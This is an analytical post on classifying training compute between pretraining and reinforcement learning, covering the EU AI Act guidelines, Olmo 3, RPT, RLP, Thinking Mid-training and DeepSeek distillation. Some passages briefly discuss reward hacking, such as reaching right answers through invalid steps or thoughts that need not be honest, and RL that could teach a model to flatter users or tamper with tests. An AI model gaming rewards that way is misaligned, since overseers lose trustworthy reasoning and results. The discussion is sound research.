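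Earlier models in the lineage raise the same problem. The compute that trained existing weights counts if a developer starts from those weights or merges them into a new model. But if the developer uses distillation, training a new model to imitate a parent model's outputs, the compute that trained the parent doesn't count. Even 10²⁶ FLOPs of RL on the parent would add nothing to the new model's total. That may be acceptable for a legal threshold, but it leaves out RL that could have influenced how the new model behaves.

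For models without systemic risk, the guidelines use a narrower measure that counts only compute contributing directly to parameter updates. They don't specify whether generating rollouts contributes directly, so a smaller model's total can still depend on whether someone counts that compute.

Nobody could work out the split from a reported total either, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. By the figures above, Grok 4's pretraining took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs and its RL took 6 × 10²⁵. An estimate that left out RL would break the rule on what to include, but it would be off by only 20%. The omission also wouldn't change whether the Act presumes systemic risk, because the total is at least thirty times the threshold with or without RL.

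### The one-third rule

The guidelines do use one ratio between two amounts of training compute. The European Commission generally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. If the company doesn't know the original's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for other models. The Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs.

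A company that passes the threshold has to document its changes and the new training data, among other duties. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company also takes on the duties for models with systemic risk.

The Commission expects a modification of this size to significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It cites no experiment for the one-third figure, and elsewhere it calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It describes the rule as forward-looking because few modifications were that large in 2025.

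This ratio avoids the problem of classifying training because it sorts compute by who used it, regardless of method. For Composer 2, the numerator is all the compute Cursor used for training, whether for next-token training, fine-tuning or RL. The denominator is the compute Kimi-K2.5's developer used to train that model, including any RL. Companies usually know which of them did which training. Some cases are unclear, such as when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. For these, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

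The rule doesn't apply to a developer that keeps training its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model, from the start of its large pretraining run, as part of the same model's lifecycle. It chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. The definition depends on when pretraining starts, but not on when it ends. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a pretraining run, the Commission might regard them as one model, despite a tenfold difference in RL compute.

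If a separate company had taken Grok 4's pretrained network and done the RL itself, using as much GPU-time as xAI had used for pretraining, whether it became the provider would depend on utilisation, because the rule counts FLOPs. It normally wouldn't become the provider at Nesov's ratio of 20%, which is below the one-third threshold, but it would at the 50% that results from training on every rollout token.

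## Olmo 3: reasoning traces in midtraining

The European rule avoids sorting one developer's training into stages, but calculating the compute ratio requires it, and midtraining is especially hard to place. Olmo 3 is a good test case because its developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the weights, training data and code, and reported how long each stage took and on how many chips. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The calculations below use the 32B reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, and its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think, which Ai2 made by continuing the same RL run for three more weeks.

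### A stage with no fixed place

Ai2 trained the base model in three steps, all with the next-token loss. The 32B model was first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. Midtraining used a 100-billion-token mixture. Ai2 ran this step twice with different random seeds and averaged the resulting weights, so it processed 200 billion tokens in total. A final step of 100 billion tokens extended the maximum text length the model could handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Two-thirds of the tokens in the final step came from the midtraining mixture.

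Whether the last step is also midtraining depends on the definition, and Liu and colleagues were right that the field has no standard one. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) places midtraining between pretraining and post-training and allows its objective to be either next-token prediction or supervised fine-tuning. It adds that some papers call this phase continued pretraining.

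Midtraining is hard to define by its position because developers order their stages differently. According to *Olmo 3*, Meta extended Llama 3.1 to long texts before midtraining, the Qwen team extended its models after midtraining, and GLM 4.5's developers waited until after supervised fine-tuning. The loss and the data don't fully define midtraining either, because it uses the same loss as pretraining and can share data with fine-tuning. Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, for example, includes 1.1 billion tokens from the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project.

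### What the mixture contains

The breakdown in *Olmo 3* can be grouped as follows:

| Material | Tokens | Share | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4B | 32% | Mostly human writing, filtered for quality |
| Code in many languages | 10.0B | 10% | Public code, half of it rearranged into fill-in-the-gap exercises |
| Python code | 10.0B | 10% | Public code that a model rewrote |
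| Mathematics | 19.2B | 19% | Models, including Qwen3 |
| Questions and answers | 13.9B | 14% | Models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3B | 8% | Models, including o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and QwQ |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1B | 6% | Existing fine-tuning collections |

Models therefore wrote or rewrote about half of what Olmo 3 read at this stage, before anyone had started to post-train it.

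Ai2 made some of the traces itself. For about 840 million tokens, it took existing math and programming problems, added notes such as common pitfalls, and had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini reason through related tasks, such as working backwards from an answer to the original problem or debugging a program. For another 159 million tokens, a program generated the problems, the same two models wrote the traces, and a second program discarded those with wrong answers. GPT-4.1 also edited 850 million tokens of existing math solutions for clarity while keeping their reasoning. The remaining 6.5 billion tokens, which include traces from QwQ and Gemini, came from collections that others had published and Ai2 filtered.

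o4-mini and QwQ had clearly been through RL, but GPT-4.1 is harder to classify because it answers without long private reasoning and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL went into it. Some text outside the traces also came from models that had been through RL. Qwen3 rewrote another 7.4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and the Qwen team used RL on its largest Qwen3 models and distilled the smaller ones from them. The share of RL-derived data in the mixture could be 8%, 16%, or, if any preference training of a chat model counts as RL, about half.

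Ai2 included traces and instructions to prepare the model for post-training, but they also helped the base model. In a test with an earlier version of the mixture, including this material raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, for the same number of tokens.

In a smaller test, Ai2 kept the special markers that chat models use to separate turns in a conversation. The base model then began to produce these markers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer find its answers. Ai2 removed the markers. A base model can evidently pick up the habits of a chat model from a small part of its training data.

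Midtraining as a whole used about 3% of the FLOPs that went into the 32B base model. It raised the model's average score in mathematics from 48.4 to 69.7 and in code from 29.8 to 39.7.

### The ratio, counted twice

We can calculate the ratio in GPU-time from the reported durations. Pretraining ran for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 GPU-days. Midtraining took 1.5 days and the long-text step took one day, both on 1,024 GPUs, so the base model took about 43,300 GPU-days in total. These durations include crashes and some evaluation.

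Ai2 ran RL on Olmo 3 Think for about five days on 224 chips (28 machines with eight chips each), or about 1,120 GPU-days. Olmo 3.1 Think added 21 days on the same number of chips, for a total of about 5,800 GPU-days.

The traces made up 8.3% of midtraining and, if Ai2 sampled the mixture evenly, about 5.5% of the long-text step. Training on them therefore took roughly 180 GPU-days.

The 6ND rule gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for the base model and 4.3 × 10²¹ for the 22 billion trace tokens it processed across both midtraining runs and the long-text step. Ai2 doesn't report FLOPs for RL, but they can be roughly estimated from its description of the hardware. Of the 224 chips, 160 generated rollouts and 64 trained the model, and the training chips spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. If they ran at 41% of peak speed the rest of the time, as in pretraining, five days of training passes would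 take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That speed is a generous assumption, because Ai2 didn't tune this part for speed. Generating the same tokens would add about a third, for a total of about 3.8 × 10²¹. Rollouts that Ai2 generated but discarded would add somewhat more.

| Model and unit | Ratio with traces as pretraining | Ratio with traces as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, GPU-time | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think, FLOPs | 0.3% | 0.7% |
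| Olmo 3.1 Think, GPU-time | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, FLOPs | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Training the base model on other models' reasoning traces took about as many FLOPs as the whole RL run for Olmo 3 Think, so counting that training as RL instead of pretraining roughly doubles the ratio. Measured in GPU-time, the ratio hardly changes, because the RL run used most of its chips to generate long rollouts slowly. The choice of unit affects the ratio more than the classification does. When the traces count as pretraining, switching units changes the ratio roughly eightfold.

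Anyone who counts traces by their origin should also count the fine-tuning that came after midtraining. Ai2 fine-tuned the 32B model on about 2.25 million examples, most of them with reasoning by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1, both trained with RL. The resulting model is an average of two runs, each of which took 36 hours on 256 GPUs. Adding those 768 GPU-days to the RL side raises the ratio for Olmo 3 Think from 3.0% to 4.8%.

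Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think share the same base model, fine-tuning and RL data, but the second had 2,300 steps of RL instead of 750. The longer run raised the score on a hard test of following instructions from 47.6 to 68.1, and the score on one mathematics competition from 72.5 to 78.1. The model's safety score also rose, from 68.8 to 83.6, although safety was not one of the four categories of RL prompts (mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat). This is one run, and *Olmo 3* doesn't isolate the cause. The language model that graded the chat answers may also have given safer ones higher scores. The result is still some evidence that the amount of RL can affect something close to a disposition, in this case for the better.

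### By loss or by origin

The argument for counting traces as pretraining is based on how they change the weights. When Olmo 3 trains on a trace by o4-mini, the text is fixed, and the update makes each next token more probable. No grader scores anything that Olmo 3 writes during midtraining, so it can't find a shortcut that appears in none of its data, earn a reward for it, and become more likely to use it again. Much of the worry about large-scale RL is about that kind of feedback on a model's own behaviour.

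Classifying by loss is also practical, because anyone with the training code can do it without knowing who wrote each document. Nobody reliably knows which recent web pages were written by a model.

The argument for counting traces as RL is that RL shaped how they are written. People seldom write down pages of working with every false start left in, but the companies that trained o4-mini and QwQ rewarded whatever working led to right answers. A model that imitates these traces learns habits that were selected by reward in another model. For the 159 million tokens with program-checked answers, Ai2 selected again by keeping only the correct traces. This filtering makes the procedure resemble RL, as in the earlier example of a million attempted problems.

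Classifying text by origin is also difficult, because some text has two sources, such as a human-written mathematics page that Qwen3 rewrote or a solution that GPT-4.1 tidied up. There is no obvious rule for dividing such text between human writing and RL. It is also unclear how much compute to reclassify, since training the student on a trace takes far less compute than the RL that shaped the teacher.

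The disagreement is over what a student model learns by imitating a teacher's reasoning traces. If it learns only the skill that a trace displays, such as checking a sum twice, then classifying training stages by their loss function misses little that matters for dispositions. If it also picks up traits that the teacher acquired through reinforcement learning, those traits reach the student through a stage that the ratio counts as pretraining.

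People cite the ratio to say how much of a model's character comes from human text and how much from reward. For that purpose, I think the origin of the training data is a better criterion than the loss, because a trace written by o4-mini isn't ordinary human text, whatever loss the student is trained with. But outsiders can apply only the loss criterion, so the version of the ratio that is easiest to calculate is a poor guide to where a model's character comes from.

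### What midtraining does to later RL

Midtraining can also change how much a given amount of RL accomplishes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on models with 100 million parameters, trained from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the numbers of animals in several parks, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. A program marks a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer are right.

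They pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then divided a fixed budget between midtraining and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and tested the resulting models on problems with up to 20. On problems with 15 or more operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved, midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%.

The best split of the budget depended on the test. Giving 80% to RL worked best on the hardest problems, but on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a model trained with 20% of the budget on RL was the most likely to succeed in a single attempt.

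Holding the budget fixed requires an exchange rate between RL and midtraining tokens. Theirs is

T ≈ (5/3) · n · r · L

where T is the equivalent number of midtraining tokens, n the number of RL problems, r the number of rollouts per problem (6), and L the length in tokens (2,048). One problem is therefore worth about 20,500 midtraining tokens. The factor of 5/3 is what results if each rollout token takes 10 FLOPs per parameter, as in the chess experiment, against 6 for a midtraining token.

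The rate doesn't quite fit the paper's runs. The RL-only run had 100 steps with a batch size of 1,024. If each step used 1,024 problems, the run is equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens under the formula, about twice the 1 billion in the midtraining-only run. RL alone would have lost despite a larger budget, which strengthens the result. If the 1,024 are rollouts instead, RL alone had only about a third of the budget, which weakens the result. The 10.8% is therefore best treated as approximate.

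Another of their experiments doesn't depend on the exchange rate, because every run has the same amount of pretraining and RL. The models pretrained on 10 billion tokens, mostly problems in one setting (such as a zoo), plus a share of very simple problems in a second setting (such as a school) that varied between runs. Each model then had RL on 200,000 samples, half from each setting. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to it. When it made up 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations, and on some tests the share solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 60%.

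All these models have the same compute ratio, yet in the second setting RL changed some of them a great deal and others hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that RL has nothing to reinforce in a model that never produces a correct solution. Midtraining on slightly harder problems helps the model produce some correct solutions for RL to reinforce.

The choice of RL problems matters for a similar reason. Starting from one pretrained model, Zhang and colleagues ran RL on 200,000 samples at each of four levels of difficulty. Training on problems just beyond the pretraining range consistently increased the share of harder problems that the model could solve within 128 attempts. For problems within the pretraining range, RL at every level made single attempts more reliable but did not increase the share solved within 128 attempts. They use this to reconcile the dispute over whether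 RL sharpens or extends what a model can do, arguing that it sharpens skills that pretraining already covered and extends those at the edge of that coverage.

They also changed what the reward measured. Rewarding only the right final answer allows a model to reach it through invalid steps, a form of reward hacking. When the reward also depended on the steps, models made fewer structural errors in their reasoning, and single-attempt scores on the hardest problems rose by 4 to 5%. A ratio of compute amounts doesn't reflect that change, although faithful reasoning is the closest thing to a disposition that these models could show.

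At a larger scale, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) asked in *Front-Loading Reasoning* whether reasoning data works better early or late in training. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were reasoning data, from a large and varied collection, a small and carefully chosen one, or both. All four then had supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL for the model pretrained without reasoning data and the one pretrained on both collections.

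On NVIDIA's website, Akter and colleagues put the average gain from early reasoning data at 16% after pretraining and 9.3% after fine-tuning, and say that the advantage grew. The first figure is a relative gain, while the second is a difference in points. After pretraining, the average score was 52.7 without reasoning data and 61.1 with it, a gain of 8.4 points, or 16%. After fine-tuning, on harder tests, the average was 26.6 without it and 35.9 with it, a gain of 9.3 points.

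RL slightly narrowed the gap between the two models. After the same fine-tuning but before RL, they averaged 36.1 and 56.9 on the eight benchmarks used after RL, according to Akter and colleagues' tables. After RL, they scored 37.9 and 56.7, so the weaker model gained about 2 points and the stronger one was almost unchanged. Akter and colleagues concluded that the gap had widened further because they compared the almost 19 points after RL with the earlier 9.3. But the 9.3 points are an average over three reasoning models and several fine-tuning datasets, two of which worked badly, while the 19 points are for the strongest model with the best fine-tuning data.

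The study is good evidence that reasoning data in pretraining has a lasting effect. Doubling the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without reasoning data raised its average from 29.9 to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with it. The study isn't evidence that such data makes RL more effective, because RL improved both models very little. The word problems support that claim better, as does the chess result that longer pretraining increased the gain from further RL.

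The NVIDIA models also show how much the classification can matter. Reasoning data makes up 200 billion of their trillion tokens. If models that had been through RL wrote all of it, classifying by origin would give a ratio of at least 25% before the NVIDIA models' own RL began, while classifying by loss would give zero.

In an extreme case, midtraining can account for gains that seem to come from RL. *Olmo 3* cites studies in which rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right raised a model's scores as much as correct rewards did. Its explanation is that midtraining data can contain the test questions, so RL of almost any kind brings out answers the model has already seen. Ai2 removed the overlap it could find between its midtraining data and its benchmarks. It also released RL data for such experiments, which it checked for overlap with both the pretraining and midtraining data. Where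 a developer hasn't done this, the RL run's compute goes into the numerator even if the improvement came from text whose training compute is in the denominator.

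## Reinforcement learning applied during pretraining

Olmo 3's midtraining clearly used a pretraining loss, and only the origin of the reasoning traces made its compute hard to classify. In some newer methods, the loss is hard to classify too. The model reads part of an existing text, writes its own thoughts about it, and gets a reward if they help it predict what comes next. Each update is RL, but it also trains the model to predict the corpus, so its compute could count as either RL or pretraining.

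### Rewarding a correct guess

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, turned next-token prediction into a reasoning task. Their method (RPT), developed mainly at Microsoft Research, has four steps:

1. A program cuts a text at some token and shows the model everything before the cut.
2. The model writes eight responses, each with some reasoning and then a guess at how the text continues.
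3. The program compares each guess with the real text.
4. GRPO makes responses with correct guesses more probable and the others less probable.

For a response with reasoning c and guess y, the reward is

R(c, y) = 1 if y exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.

If the model wrote no reasoning and guessed a single token, its expected reward would be p, the probability it gives to the real next token. The gradient of p is p · ∇ log p, which is the pretraining update multiplied by p. RPT without reasoning would therefore move the weights in the same direction as pretraining at each position, but only slightly where p is small.

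The two objectives still favour different predictions. Suppose 60% of writers would continue a sentence with one word and 40% with another. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives these words probabilities of 60% and 40%, while the RPT reward is highest when the model always guesses the more common word.

RPT takes a lot of compute, because the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to predict one token. Dong and colleagues therefore used a small model to find the positions where the next token was hard to predict, and trained only on those.

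Despite its name, RPT was tested late in the pipeline. The experiments started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B because it could reason to some extent. DeepSeek had already trained this model to imitate R1, which was itself trained with RL. The text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, not a sample of the web.

On the easiest of three sets of test tokens, the starting model guessed 41.6% correctly without reasoning and only 3.3% when it reasoned first. After RPT, it guessed 45.1% correctly with reasoning, so most of the training went into making reasoning usable for this task. After further RL on problems with checkable answers, the RPT model solved 58.3% of a set of such problems, compared with 52.7% for the starting model after the same RL.

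Dong and colleagues also trained the starting model on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss. Its score on those problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, and RL raised it only to 13.0%. This is a weak comparison because imitating short written solutions probably disrupted the long reasoning the model had learned from R1.

### Rewarding a useful thought

RPT gives no credit to reasoning that makes the right token more likely but not likely enough to be guessed. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a study led from NVIDIA, give partial credit. Their model writes a thought c before the token xₜ, and the reward is

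r(c) = log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated average of the model's own recent weights, without any thought. The reward is positive when the model with the thought gives the real token a higher probability than this baseline does.

For example, take the sentence "The train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours, so its average speed is 72 km/h", and let xₜ be "72". Suppose the baseline gives "72" a probability of 0.2, and the model writes four thoughts. With logarithms to base 2, the rewards are in bits:

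| Thought | Probability of "72" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides 180 by 2.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimates a speed just above 70 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Repeats the sentence | 0.2 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Multiplies 180 by 2.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −2 |

Each thought's advantage is its reward minus the group's average of 0.5, multiplied by 4/3 because that average includes the thought's own reward. The update makes the first two thoughts more probable and the other two less probable. It applies only to the tokens of the thoughts. According to the method section, there is no ordinary next-token loss, although the introduction describes mixing that loss with the reinforcement-learning objective.

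The baseline has no effect on these advantages. If the baseline had given "72" a probability of 0.05, the rewards would have been 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the advantages would have been the same. Hatamizadeh and colleagues update the baseline slowly, partly to prevent reward hacking, but in their formulas the baseline cancels out of the update. The training depends only on log pθ(xₜ | …, c), the quantity that pretraining raises, with the model's thought added to the context.

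They also prove that the average of this quantity over thoughts can't exceed the log of the average probability. In the example, the quantity's average is −1.82 bits, and the log of the average probability (0.375) is −1.42 bits. Raising the quantity's average therefore raises a lower limit on how well the model predicts the text when its predictions are averaged over thoughts. RLP uses an RL algorithm, but its objective is very close to the pretraining objective.

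RLP also takes a lot of compute. Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document, generating 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each for it. RLP on 170 million tokens of text still took as many FLOPs as ordinary training on 6 billion, or about 35 times as many per token. At equal FLOPs, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science tests after RLP and 38.0% after ordinary training.

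Their most striking result is for a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. A version pretrained on 19.8 trillion tokens and then trained with RLP on 250 million more averaged 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for a version with the full 20 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. If RLP again used 35 times as much compute per token, it took about 0.04% of the compute used for pretraining.

The RLP paper says that these gains "compound" with post-training, but the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. After identical fine-tuning and RL, the version with RLP averaged 68.1% and the version without it averaged 65.3%. Before post-training, the version without RLP had scored 25% on a test with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. Some of RLP's early lead probably came just from learning how to answer such questions.

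### Writing thoughts into the corpus

Meta's method, Thinking Mid-training, trains a model to imitate a teacher's thoughts and also applies RL to the model's own thoughts. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3-8B, which they chose because it had not been through midtraining.

The researchers first cut web pages and mathematical text into chunks. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then inserted thoughts wherever a reasoning step seemed useful, leaving the original words in place. In the supervised phase, the researchers trained Llama on half of these chunks, including the inserted thoughts, using the next-token loss. This phase is much like Olmo 3's midtraining on fixed traces.

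For the RL phase, they split each of the remaining chunks in two. Llama read the first part, wrote its thoughts, and then continued the text. gpt-oss-120b compared this continuation with the real one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched well enough, for instance in meaning, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) likewise has a model reason about the next stretch of a text, such as a sentence, and finds exact matching too strict.

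Finally, Llama went through ordinary RL on mathematics problems. Meta's *Thinking Mid-training*, a web summary of the work, reports a 3.2-fold improvement in average accuracy over RL applied directly to the base model. The full results show where that gain came from:

| Training before the final RL | Average accuracy after it |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Raw text | 16.5% |
| Supervised phase only | 34.8% |
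| Supervised phase and RL phase | 38.4% |

The supervised phase alone, in which the model imitates another model's thoughts, accounts for about 86% of the 3.2-fold gain. The comparison also favours the method because the base model initially solved only about 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, so direct RL had very few correct answers to reinforce.

The gain nearly disappeared on a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. Before any post-training, its mean score on five tests was 59.0%. The supervised phase lowered this to 42.9%, and the RL phase raised it to 59.5%.

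### How early RL can begin

RPT and RLP both started from models already trained on trillions of tokens. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked how much pretraining a model needs before RL works. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL on checkpoints saved at intervals during pretraining. They used ordinary RL, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, but applied it earlier than usual.

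After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of school mathematics problems solved in a single attempt from about 2% to 18% in the runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by RL.

RL applied directly to the saved versions also raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts, but RL after fine-tuning slightly lowered it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the sharpening seen in earlier studies results largely from the fine-tuning before RL. That would fit the chess experiment, in which every RL run followed fine-tuning and RL did little to improve the larger models' success within 16 attempts.

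On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining corpus increased the improvement from RL, while quadrupling the number of parameters barely changed it. The added text came from Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, so it probably included traces generated by RL-trained models.

Bansal and colleagues also tried doing both kinds of training at once. At every step, they computed one update from RL and one from fine-tuning and applied the average. This gave the best results within 32 attempts of any method that used one worked solution per problem, but worse results in a single attempt. The two kinds of training no longer happen in any order, but someone could still calculate a compute ratio, because each update has its own batch and its compute can be counted separately. In RPT and RLP, by contrast, a single update is both RL and pretraining.

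No developer seems to have reported using any of these methods in a production model, and the largest models in the RPT and RLP experiments have 14 billion parameters. For Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B, NVIDIA lists pretraining, more pretraining to predict several tokens at once, fine-tuning, RL and compression, but not RLP. In *Stage 2*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for Nemotron 3 Super, RL starts from the fine-tuned model as usual. Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA, who worked on RLP, said in VentureBeat's *Nvidia researchers boost LLMs reasoning skills by getting them to think* that RLP is meant to make later stages more effective, not to replace them. Other companies may use such methods without saying so.

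### Three labels that disagree

A stage of training can count as pretraining or RL because of its algorithm, its data or its position in the pipeline. In the chess experiment all three criteria gave the same answer. They no longer do:

| Training | By algorithm | By data | By position |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on chess puzzles | RL | RL | RL |
| Olmo 3's midtraining on traces | Pretraining | RL | Pretraining |
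| RPT, as tested | RL | Pretraining | RL |
| RLP on web text | RL | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Thinking Mid-training, RL phase | RL | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| RL from early checkpoints | RL | RL | Pretraining |

The choice can change the ratio a great deal. Take the earlier model with 10¹¹ active parameters and 10¹³ tokens of pretraining, and suppose its developer uses RLP for 1% of those tokens. At 35 times the usual compute per token, that 1% takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, compared with 5.9 × 10²⁴ for the other 99%. Before any post-training, the ratio is about 35% if compute is classified by algorithm and zero if it is classified by data or position.

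The terms are also changing meaning. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses "pre-train space" to mean the probability distribution that the RL algorithm changes, rather than a corpus or a training stage. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning already share one rule, and proposes extending it to RL. If developers adopted that proposal, the algorithm would no longer distinguish RL compute from pretraining compute.

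### What the reward measures

Classifying RPT and RLP as RL because of their algorithm probably overstates their effect on a model's dispositions. Hubinger's concern was about RL on tasks where resources and influence help a model succeed. In RPT and RLP, the text is already written, so the model can't change what it has to predict. It also has no user to flatter and no test to tamper with. I would therefore worry far less about RPT and RLP than about the same amount of RL on running simulated companies.

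Labelling by data has the opposite problem, because no human wrote the thoughts. The algorithm selects them only for how much they help prediction, and nothing in the reward requires them to be readable or honest. Dong and colleagues argue that checking predictions against real text minimises reward hacking. That is reasonable for the predictions, but the check doesn't cover the thoughts.

The reasoning can also differ from what a person would think while writing the text. In one published example, the model generated reasoning that described the passage as similar to teaching material and listed "examples", "steps" and "methods" as likely next words, as an observer might when guessing what the author will write. The published tests of RPT, RLP and Thinking Mid-training measure accuracy, mostly in mathematics and science, so it is unknown whether this kind of reasoning affects how a model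 later behaves as an assistant.

The point at which RL starts could matter if, as Tice and colleagues argue, later training has difficulty overwriting early tendencies. Bansal and colleagues started the same RL at many points in pretraining, a design that could test this, but they measured only skills. In their experiments, fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, displaced more of what the model had learned than RL did, as measured by general tests. Fine-tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged.

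The best evidence on behaviour comes from another experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which the reward has little to do with matching the corpus. They continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by having it complete passages from standard pretraining corpora, selecting passages with particularly unsafe content for the safety run. A judge model scored the completions for quality and for either safety or factual accuracy. Rewarding safety produced an average safety score of 91.1, compared with 75.5 after ordinary training on the same corpus. Rewarding factual accuracy produced a factual accuracy score of 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training. Improving one did not automatically improve the other. All three labels are the same for both runs, so they can't explain why different behaviour improved.

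When the same architecture was trained from scratch, most of the safety gain came without RL. With the ordinary next-token loss, the model scored 85.2 for safety when trained on the original text and 96.7 when trained on text that another model had rewritten to be safe. Letting a judge choose between the rewrite and the model's own attempt raised the score only to 97.5, though it improved writing quality much more. This version was also trained with the next-token loss, on the chosen text, so it is debatable whether it counts as RL.

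These safety scores can be misleading. In the continued-pretraining experiments, one model trained on its own outputs without a judge scored 99.5 for safety even though it ended up writing meaningless strings of words.

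## DeepSeek from V3 to V4: RL passed on by distillation

RPT and RLP are still experimental, but developers routinely use distillation to make models they release. A student model that imitates a teacher trained with RL can acquire some of the effects of that training without any RL of its own. DeepSeek's technical reports describe several cases of this, including some where two models each learned from the other.

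### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Both come from the same base model, V3-Base, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give the GPU-time for each stage, all on Nvidia's H800 chips:

| Stage | Thousand GPU-hours | Relative to V3-Base |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base, pretraining and extension to long texts | 2,783 | 100% |
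| V3, post-training | 5 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero, RL | 101 | 3.6% |
| R1, making the fine-tuning data | 5 | 0.2% |
| R1, training | 41 | 1.5% |

V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training include fine-tuning as well as RL, so its ratio of RL to pretraining compute is below 0.2%. But DeepSeek also trained V3 to imitate some of the reasoning of an R1-series model, including its habits of checking and reconsidering its work. DeepSeek doesn't say which model this was, and its cost figures for V3 leave out earlier research. If the teacher's RL took as much compute as R1-Zero's, including it would raise V3's ratio to 3.8%.

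DeepSeek made R1 in five steps:

1. It applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, without fine-tuning first, to make a model called R1-Zero. Over about 5.3 million rollouts, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.
2. R1-Zero attempted thousands more problems. DeepSeek kept readable attempts with correct answers, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more conversational style.
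3. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the rewritten attempts and then applied RL.
4. It collected good outputs from the resulting model, added material on other subjects, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the mixture.
5. It applied a second round of RL.

The fourth step started again from V3-Base, according to the training settings in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 therefore contains neither R1-Zero's weights nor those from the first round of RL. Both runs affected R1 only through the text they produced.

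R1's ratio is at most 1.5% if only its own training counts, and about 5% if R1-Zero's RL and the compute used to make the data are included. Reclassifying text by origin, as in the Olmo 3 example, would hardly change the lower figure, because 5,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would total 50 million tokens, about 0.0003% of what V3-Base was trained on. R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours of RL affected R1 through roughly that much text.

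V3 also influenced R1. Besides rewriting R1-Zero's attempts, it compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek used those comparisons to train the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that R1 also reused V3's fine-tuning data for tasks other than reasoning. V3 thus learned from one R1-series model and helped to train and grade another. No version of the compute ratio considered so far includes a model's influence as a grader.

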